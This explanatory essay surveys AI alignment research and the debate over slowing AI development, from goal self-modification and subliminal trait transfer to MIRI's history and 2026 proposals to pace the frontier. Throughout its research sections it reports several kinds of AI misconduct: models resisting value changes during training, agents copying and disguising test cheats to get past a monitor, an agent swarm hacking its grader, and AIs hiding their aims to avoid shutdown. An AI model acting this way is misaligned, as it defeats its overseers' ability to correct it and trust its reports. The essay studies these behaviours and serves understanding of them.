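Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) showed in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that the argument depends on how an agent values the future. They imagine an AI that plays chess through a text interface with a bug. The AI can type a command that replaces its goal with one that every possible outcome satisfies perfectly.

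Suppose it has ten games left and expects to win six of them if it keeps its goal. If it rewrites its goal, it will stop trying and win none. The table gives the value of each action under three ways of judging the future.

| How the agent judges the future | Keep the goal | Rewrite the goal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the goal it will have then | 6 | 10 | Rewrite |
| By its current goal, foreseeing that it will stop trying | 6 | 0 | Keep |
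| By its current goal, without foreseeing that it will stop trying | 6 | 6 | No preference |

Everitt and his colleagues distinguish hedonistic, realistic and ignorant agents. The hedonistic agent adds up *u*ₖ₊₁, the goal it will have after step *k*, over its future. The realistic agent instead adds up *u*₁, its present goal. The ignorant agent also uses *u*₁, but it assumes it will keep behaving as it does now, so it could damage itself by accident.

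"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" proves that a "realistic" agent, which predicts the effects of changing itself and judges them by its current goal, makes only changes that leave it acting as well as possible by its original goal. The proof assumes that the agent knows exactly what each change will do. It also covers only changes to the agent itself, so a chess AI that values reward could still tamper with the reward signal, as a Gödel machine could.

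Everitt and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning can produce hedonistic agents. A language model may not evaluate its future in any of these three ways, so we can't use the theorem to predict what it will do. Some models have acted to preserve their existing values during training, as a realistic agent would.

It is good for an AI's values to persist only if they are the ones its designers intended, because a realistic agent also resists correction when its values are wrong, like the AI that insists on painting cars green. An agent whose goal is meant to change gradually as it learns what its designers want may even rewrite itself to stop learning.

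### When the concepts in a goal change

An agent can also lose its goal by learning that the world doesn't contain the things the goal refers to. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. Suppose eighteenth-century engineers had built an AI to prevent the release of phlogiston, which many chemists then believed escaped from burning things. Once the AI learned modern chemistry, it would find that phlogiston does not exist. It could decide that its real goal was to prevent fires, or to prevent oxidation, which would also require stopping people from breathing.

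Bostrom treats this as translating the old goal into new concepts. But the old goal doesn't determine which translation is right, so an agent could sincerely try to preserve its goal and end up with one its designers would hate. In *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), Totschnig goes further and argues that a general AI may well change its final goal as its understanding of the world develops. He thinks the opposite view rests on questionable assumptions about what goals and values are. In a reply, Louise Dennis agrees that a rational agent might choose to change its goal, but doubts that an AI would be purely rational, meaning that it always maximizes a utility function.

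Somebody also has to judge whether the new goal is the same as the old one. Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, argues that this requires a standard that the modification doesn't change. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, kept its benchmarks fixed while its agents rewrote their code. A system that can also rewrite the standard has no fixed standard for checking whether its values persisted. Companies that train language models can at least keep their tests outside the model.

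### A preference hidden in numbers

A company does not need its old model's consent to train a new one. The old model can still influence the new one's values through the text it writes, the scores it gives and the research it does. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that it can do this through text that seems to have nothing to do with values, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the basic procedure:

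1. Researchers give a *teacher* model a trait, for instance by instructing it to love cats.
2. They collect its answers to unrelated requests, such as requests to continue a list of numbers.
3. They train a *student* model on these requests and answers.
4. They ask the student about its preferences.

The student can come to share the teacher's preference even if the researchers first remove every explicit reference to the animal.

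Cloud and his colleagues attributed this to the teacher and student starting as copies of the same model. Giving the teacher a love of cats slightly changes many of its weights, which also affects the numbers it writes. When the student learns to write the same numbers, its weights move in a similar direction, so it acquires the love of cats too. The researchers did not find the effect when the models had started from different random weights.

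In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much a student model has to share with its teacher to pick up the teacher's preference. They used Pythia, a family of small language models, some of which differ only in their starting weights or in the order of their training data. They measured how likely each student was to name the teacher's favorite animal, and compared the result with that of control students trained on numbers from a model without the preference. The last column covers only the runs in which the student scored higher than every control.

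| What the teacher and student share | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| The same trained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The teacher and student therefore don't need to share a model, but the effect is much stronger and more reliable when they do. In OLMo, another family of models, the median gain was 9.6 points with the same model and 2.5 points when both the starting weights and the training text differed. These results contradict *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), which argues that the student must share the teacher's starting weights to trace the numbers back to the same preference. In one rare case, a Pythia student that shared neither weights nor data order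 with its teacher gained 61 points.

The advantage of a shared model disappeared when Tang and colleagues had the student write ordinary text and learn, at each word, to match the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next word. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. The text never mentioned bears, but the teacher's probabilities included one for the word "bear". In a version of this training that used only the teacher's ten most likely words, removing animal names from the calculation greatly reduced the effect. Developers increasingly use this kind of training, so they cannot rely on different starting weights to block unwanted traits.

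Inspecting the data may not help either. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the teacher's answers, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. Pythia students trained on the random lists still acquired 40–92% of the original effect, though OLMo students acquired only 5–36%. No single random list would look suspicious to a reader.

A model can also pass on a trait by grading another model's answers. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student trains only on its own answers, and a judge model with a hidden preference scores them. The student picks up the preference through small differences in how the judge ranks those answers. The researchers detected no transfer when they built a judge with the same preference on a different model.

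A student may inherit its teacher's traits imprecisely. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a student often becomes more likely to express traits related to the teacher's, so the student of a teacher that loves emerald might choose another green. The usual experiments also use a teacher that likes the thing being tested, so according to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), nobody can tell whether the student has acquired the liking or only the concept. A student that keeps naming owls, for example, may only have become more likely to mention them. Most of Tang's detailed results come from models with 160 million parameters and concern preferences for animals, which are much simpler than a disposition to be honest under pressure.

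Through subliminal learning, a model's traits can persist in its successors even if the model does nothing to protect them. An unwanted trait could be passed on as easily as an intended one, and a developer who doesn't know about the trait will not think to test for it.

### Agents that learn from their own experience

An agent's behavior can also drift between one training run and the next. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that improve themselves through practice. In one system, a model invents coding problems, solves them and trains on the results. Its creators did not intend to change how it responds to harmful requests, but every version that Shao's team tested was less safe after this training. Safety declined gradually over 200 steps, with measurements taken every ten steps.

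Other agents drifted without any change to their weights. Shao and his colleagues had a coding agent work through real software problems for three rounds and write down the strategies that had worked. They then let it use these notes while responding to requests for harmful code. It refused 54.4% of the requests, down from 99.4% before it had any notes, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

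This resembles the mistake of Everitt's ignorant agent, since nothing in the procedure checks how a note will change later behavior. But deleting the notes restores the original agent, while drift in the weights is harder to undo unless the developer has kept an earlier copy.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes how the same danger arises. An agent saves the interactions that earned good feedback, then retrieves similar ones to guide new decisions. If refunds earn good ratings, a customer service agent may start offering them to people who have not asked. In one of Shao's cases, a medical agent whose memory favored reassurance told a user who had been shot to take deep breaths. Leading models chose such actions in more than 60% of 40 test cases. The researchers wrote the memories in those cases themselves, so the figure doesn't show how often the problem would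 arise in ordinary use.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

An agent can also pick up bad behavior from other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests, so an honest agent had to fail the faulty test or report it.

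When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could read a record of its teammates' submissions. Of the agents who saw a cheat that the system had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer checked the submissions, it rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

Vaid also tested whether the cheating persisted. When agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70% of those who had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated, against 32% of those who had not. The difference was much smaller when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, at 39% against 32%. Vaid did not test whether the cheating would persist if accepted cheats entered a later model's training data, which is the most obvious way for it to become permanent.

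An AI that runs as thousands of copies may not always act as a single agent. Vaid put 256 agents into each of several networks, planted one cheater in each network, and let every agent see the work of six neighbors. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Both groups had the same weights and instructions, so identical copies can behave differently depending on what they have just read.

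The spread is not inevitable. In one experiment, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after one honest agent posted a warning, and two after two warnings. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may partly explain this, but cites another experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

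### AI researchers that train other models

The most direct way for a model to shape its successor is to design its training. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten faults in small open models, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour on one chip and receive a score on several benchmarks. The agents could not see the test questions, and the researchers discarded any method that made the model significantly worse at general tasks.

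The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on a benchmark the agents had never tried to improve and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

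The rules barred the agents from training the small models on the agents' own answers, which blocked one route for subliminal learning. Most methods used text that the small model had written itself. People had also chosen the faults and benchmarks, so a successful method moved the model toward their standards, whatever Claude's values were.

Chen and colleagues then came closer to testing a model that trains its successor. They had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, before it had received most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested over 50 sets of training examples. The best set had only about 2,400 examples and raised the model's score on an audit of the ten faults to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 was training the model to score well on that same audit, so the result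 may overstate how well the training works elsewhere. The two models were also only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, while in an intelligence explosion models would have to keep training successors, eventually including ones far more capable than any tested here.

The agents sometimes cheated too. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but some agents disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from these attempts. They note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring.

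The approach also works only on faults that can be measured. If nobody has thought to test for a fault in a new model, the agents have no score to improve and may leave it in place. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their corrections survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, so a model could pass the audit and lose the improvement later in training.

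## From building the first Friendly AI to asking for a halt

The organization that started work on Friendly AI now thinks that nobody will solve the problem in time, and wants governments to stop companies from building more powerful AI. Yudkowsky founded it as the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because he assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. He gave up this assumption after studying the problem. According to MIRI (2024), around 2003 the institute began to focus mainly on how to give AI the intended goals, a problem now called alignment.

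### The original plan

In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues explained why the institute did not ask for a ban. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had suggested restricting dangerous technologies worldwide. They answered that a restrictive treaty would be difficult to enforce because AI offered competitive advantages and could help to eradicate diseases and avert nuclear war. They argued that if somebody was going to build a self-improving AI anyway, it was best to make sure that the first one was Friendly. They compared the first self-improving AI to the first molecule that could copy itself, which was crude but shaped all later life because it came first.

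The institute admitted that it was too small to do all the research itself and hoped to get others started. It also supported work on international cooperation, to avoid an arms race that the developer most willing to sacrifice safety might win.

That race was the plan's main weakness. If the first system gains a decisive advantage, a safe design that arrives a month after a careless one is useless. The safe project has to do everything its rivals do, solve an extra problem they ignore, and still finish first.

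### Two early critics

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had been the institute's director of research, criticized its reasoning in a 2010 essay, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. The "scary idea" was that anyone who built advanced AI without something close to a proof of its safety would very probably end the human race. Goertzel had found no convincing written argument for this. He argued that engineers would design an AI for human purposes and teach it among people, so it would not be a mind picked at random from all possible minds, which might well be indifferent to people. He also doubted that an AI of roughly human ability would quickly become far more capable than people, and thought that researchers would learn more about machine ethics from early AI systems than from theory.

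Luke Muehlhauser, who was running the institute by 2012, replied in a published dialogue with Goertzel that the danger did not depend on random minds, because AIs with very different goals would all have reasons to acquire resources. The institute's 2010 paper also answers the proposal to learn from early systems, by arguing that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it was powerful, since people would otherwise shut it down.

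Goertzel was right that researchers would learn a lot from early systems, and much of what they now know about reward hacking comes from watching models do it. But the institute's point still limits what they can conclude from a model's good behavior, especially once the model can tell that it is being tested.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* in 2012. He argued that an AI built to maximize a supposedly Friendly goal would be extremely dangerous even if experts had checked the theory, because they could have missed a mistake. He preferred a *tool*, which works out an answer and shows it to a person, to an *agent*, which acts on the answer. Google Maps is a tool in this sense, because it calculates a route but doesn't drive the car. He also thought the institute's scenario required too many separate things to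 be true, and he doubted that the institute was competent enough to deserve donations.

Yudkowsky replied that a tool which makes plans has to rank possible outcomes, so it needs a standard for what counts as good, just as an agent does. A driver can easily check a route, but a person who asks for a cure for a disease and receives ten thousand steps of unfamiliar biology can only trust the plan or reject it. He added that the proofs the institute wanted were meant to show that an AI's goals would survive self-modification, and could not guarantee a good outcome. Muehlhauser accepted much of the criticism of how the institute was run.

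Yudkowsky's reply shows that a tool is not automatically safe, but a person who can reject a plan still has more control than one who can't. Commercial demand turned out to be a bigger problem for Karnofsky's proposal. Early chatbots were close to his idea of a tool, but companies soon turned them into agents because customers wanted the work done for them. Karnofsky later took the institute's concerns much more seriously. Open Philanthropy, the foundation he helped start, gave the institute $4.38 million in 2020, according to MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020).

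### One act to stop all other projects

MIRI's researchers gradually lowered their goal for the first AI, from working out what humanity wants to carrying out a "pivotal act" that would stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. Yudkowsky's usual example is an AI that builds tiny machines to destroy every graphics chip in the world. He does not recommend this act, but uses it to show how much power a pivotal act would need. An AI that could stop every other project would also be powerful enough to kill everyone if its makers had made a mistake. An AI that only writes good policy papers is probably safe, but it would not stop the other projects.

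Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who once worked at MIRI, objected to this in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). He thought the arguments for having one team forcibly shut down all the others were flawed, and that planning to do so harms any institution. Other developers and governments have good reason to fear a company that plans to disable their projects. They will share less with it, hurry to finish before it does, and perhaps attack it. The company may also find it harder to trust its own staff, since each of them could be helping to seize enormous power. Critch noted that the successful AI companies did not seem to hold this philosophy.

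*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* proposed spreading the change over many acts by many people and institutions. It conceded that this approach takes more coordination, but suggested that it might be more feasible and involve less extreme risks.

Some readers liked the idea of a shared process but objected to making pivotal acts taboo. If the danger is real and institutions fail to respond, someone needs to have already thought about what would be enough. A shared process also has to finish before the least careful developer does. MIRI says that until recently it had much more hope in a solution that used aligned AI than in an international agreement, because an agreement would so obviously be difficult to enforce.

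That is a reasonable answer if cooperation is hopeless, but it doesn't remove the harm Critch described. The plan makes cooperation less likely, and so helps create the situation that is supposed to justify it.

### Why MIRI gave up on a technical solution in time

From 2013, MIRI focused on the mathematical foundations of agents, including the work on tiling. In 2017 it started a larger, mostly secret project to find a new basis for AI that people could align. This basis was meant not to rely on gradient descent, which trains today's models through many small corrections.

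In December 2020, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that this project had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work, partly because they thought they were moving too slowly to finish before somebody built AI with general human abilities. Soares did not know whether they had carried the project out badly, whether the problem was too hard, or whether the theory was wrong. Since MIRI published little of this research, outsiders can't judge which of his explanations is right.

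MIRI was no more optimistic about anyone else's work, because it thought most researchers were avoiding the central difficulties or assuming them away. The abilities of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then convinced some of its staff that dangerous AI might need few or no new ideas. In an autumn 2023 poll, the median forecast among MIRI's researchers was that AI with general human abilities was nine years away.

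Meanwhile, the public took the risk more seriously than MIRI had expected. In a March 2023 *TIME* article, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs. The article was the magazine's most-read page for a week. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

MIRI made policy and public communication its priority that year. It sought an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understand it far better. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) describes a halt lasting "a very long time". Duleba (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, states the objective as "Shut it Down". If governments were not ready for that, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project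 or the whole field later.

MIRI says it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never developed superintelligence. But Yudkowsky and Soares think people should first find ways to make themselves more intelligent, for instance by running human minds as software, and leave alignment to those smarter people.

MIRI made the change mainly because it had lost hope in research. It wrote that its policy work was "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan it knew of looked worse. But Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, thought the organization was better at research than at public campaigns and would have more influence by producing technical evidence for regulators and AI companies.

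One commenter on the announcement made a stronger objection, that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to the problem, and many of them shared the same basic concepts. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether, the substance they thought carried light, until Einstein found concepts that did without it. If alignment researchers have a similar misconception, their failures are weak evidence that the problem can't be solved. This is a good reason to keep funding unusual research, but nobody can count on such a breakthrough before a deadline.

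### If anyone builds it

Yudkowsky and Soares made their case to general readers in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers train an AI until it behaves well rather than writing its goals, and that this can produce drives that merely coincided with good behavior during training. Evolution gave people a taste for sweetness because sugar supplied energy, and people now satisfy it with diet drinks that supply almost none. A superintelligence with similarly misdirected drives would find other uses for the resources that keep people alive, and people would lose any fight with it. Nobody could learn from the mistake, because the first real test of the AI's goals would come when it was already strong enough to win.

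In this version of the first-mover argument, the first self-improving AI still decides the future, but its makers gain nothing, whoever they are, which is why the word "anyone" is in the title.

The evidence on trained models supports part of this argument. Models pick up traits their developers did not intend, and some agents hide their cheating. But researchers have also reduced many of the faults they could measure, and nobody has shown that the remaining ones must become fatal in a more capable model. The evidence therefore supports a claim of serious risk better than the near certainty in the title.

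The book proposes a treaty under which nobody could own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international inspection. Countries would have to be willing to destroy a data center that broke the rules. The treaty partly answers the institute's objection from 2010, because the most powerful AI now comes from huge buildings full of specialized chips, which are easier for inspectors to find than a program on a desktop computer. But better algorithms would weaken the limit. If they cut the compute needed for a given ability tenfold each year, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take only 100 in three years. Yudkowsky and Soares would therefore also ban the publication of research that makes AI training more efficient.

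### Careful builders at the frontier

Anthropic's Dario Amodei accepts that companies could lose control of their AI but continues to build it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk depends on how developers train, test and restrain their models. He wants Anthropic to cause a "Race to the Top", in which its competitors copy its safety practices. He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of these practices to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this.

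Amodei admits that although staying in the lead gives a company more influence over the others, it also speeds up the whole field. That influence should work best for practices that take little time or money to copy. Rivals may admire a company that loses six months to a precaution, but the delay gives them a reason not to follow it.

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or pause work on the most advanced AI. It was asking for the means to carry out a slowdown, though Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety* reported this as a call for the slowdown itself. Anthropic expected to pause only if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. It argued that if it stopped alone, another company would take the lead and the world would gain little time to deliberate.

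Anthropic also explained that verification is difficult because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, the chips have many other uses, and anyone who secretly continued could take the lead. An agreement also has to settle what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Countries took decades to solve such problems for nuclear missiles. The option Anthropic wants is close to MIRI's off switch, which MIRI would use now if governments agreed.

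### The calls to slow down in September 2026

On September 12, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the software company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. The attack did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the entire internet.

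He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with nearly the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous AI. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Current models are much more informative, so he expects an extra year or two of research on them to reduce the risk greatly. Goertzel made a similar argument in 2010.

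Days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic and the industry, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic boss Amodei calls for AI slowdown* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly agreed with Amodei. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition leads to the worst outcomes but questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that every company observes would preserve the leader's position, which is a good reason for someone else to set the terms, though it doesn't make a slowdown a bad idea.

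On September 28, a group that included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto published a paper warning about an intelligence explosion. The chief scientist of OpenAI, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-founder of Anthropic also signed it. The paper, which GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarizes, repeats much of the first-mover argument. According to the paper, an explosion could turn modest leads into decisive ones, and even the prospect of a decisive lead could provoke international conflict.

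The group asks governments to place auditors inside AI companies, limit how fast capabilities grow, and prepare agreements to slow progress if necessary. It doesn't ask for an immediate halt. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that the group considers an explosion far from certain, because shortages of compute, diminishing returns or slow training runs could prevent it. But the group warns that there may be no time to act once one begins.

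### How much time a waiting period buys

In November, Amodei rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are too great to give up, and that it can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this.

He instead proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly better model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own.

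Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if six more generations of models lead to a takeover, waiting 14 days for each would delay it by only 84 days. The actual delay would be even shorter, because the company can keep using its previous model while it waits. If the old model makes research twice as fast as people alone and the new one makes it three times as fast, the company does 28 days' worth of work in each 14-day wait instead of 42. It makes up the difference in under five days once it can use the new model, so six waits would delay it by about four weeks in total.

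*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reaches similar figures with the AI Futures Project's model. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout a takeoff, AI that fully automates AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are median estimates with wide uncertainty, but they are all well short of the year or two Amodei wants.

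Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, which would show China that they are serious, while the United States tries hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, the companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing. Christiano has also called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. Mowshowitz says he has seen no plan that would make superintelligence in 2027 likely to go well.

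Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop regardless of what its rivals do, because anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it. That follows if stopping would cause a delay. It might not if a less careful company took the lead, as Anthropic expects, unless the example of a leading company giving up its business changed what governments and competitors were willing to do.

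### One premise, opposite conclusions

People who want to race and people who want to stop both start from the idea that whoever builds powerful AI first will shape everything afterwards. In an essay on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI because the leaders can shape the rules that govern it, and that America should avoid helping China catch up. MIRI uses the same idea to argue that nobody should go first. The two sides disagree mainly on two other questions.

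| Position | Can developers make the first system safe in time? | Can governments enforce a halt? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The institute, 2010 | Perhaps, with enough research | Hardly | Make the first one Friendly |
| MIRI, 2024 | Very unlikely | Unlikely, but the best chance left | Halt everywhere |
| Amodei, 2026 | Yes, with care and more time | No | Keep building, but more slowly |
| Lifland, 2026 | Only after many years | Perhaps, with China's agreement | Pause, then negotiate |

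They also disagree about what it means to lose. If the winner can control its AI, the losers live under the winner's rule, so it matters a great deal whether the winner is a democracy or a dictatorship. If nobody can control the AI, an American victory is as bad as a Chinese one.

Whether a careful developer improves the odds of a good outcome by racing depends on how much its racing hurries everyone, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the careful developer's AI would turn out well 80% of the time and a careless rival's 40% of the time. If the careful developer holds back, it has a 30% chance of finishing first, and the overall chance of a good outcome is 52%. If it races and raises its chance of finishing first to 60%, the overall chance rises to 64%. But if its racing also hurries everyone, so that each developer's AI becomes 15 percentage points less likely to turn out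 well, the overall chance falls to 49%, which is lower than if it had held back.

MIRI would put the odds far lower. If the odds are 2% for the careful developer and 1% for its rival, racing raises the chance of a good outcome only from 1.3% to 1.6%. Attempting a treaty would then be better even with only a 5% chance of it leading to a good future.
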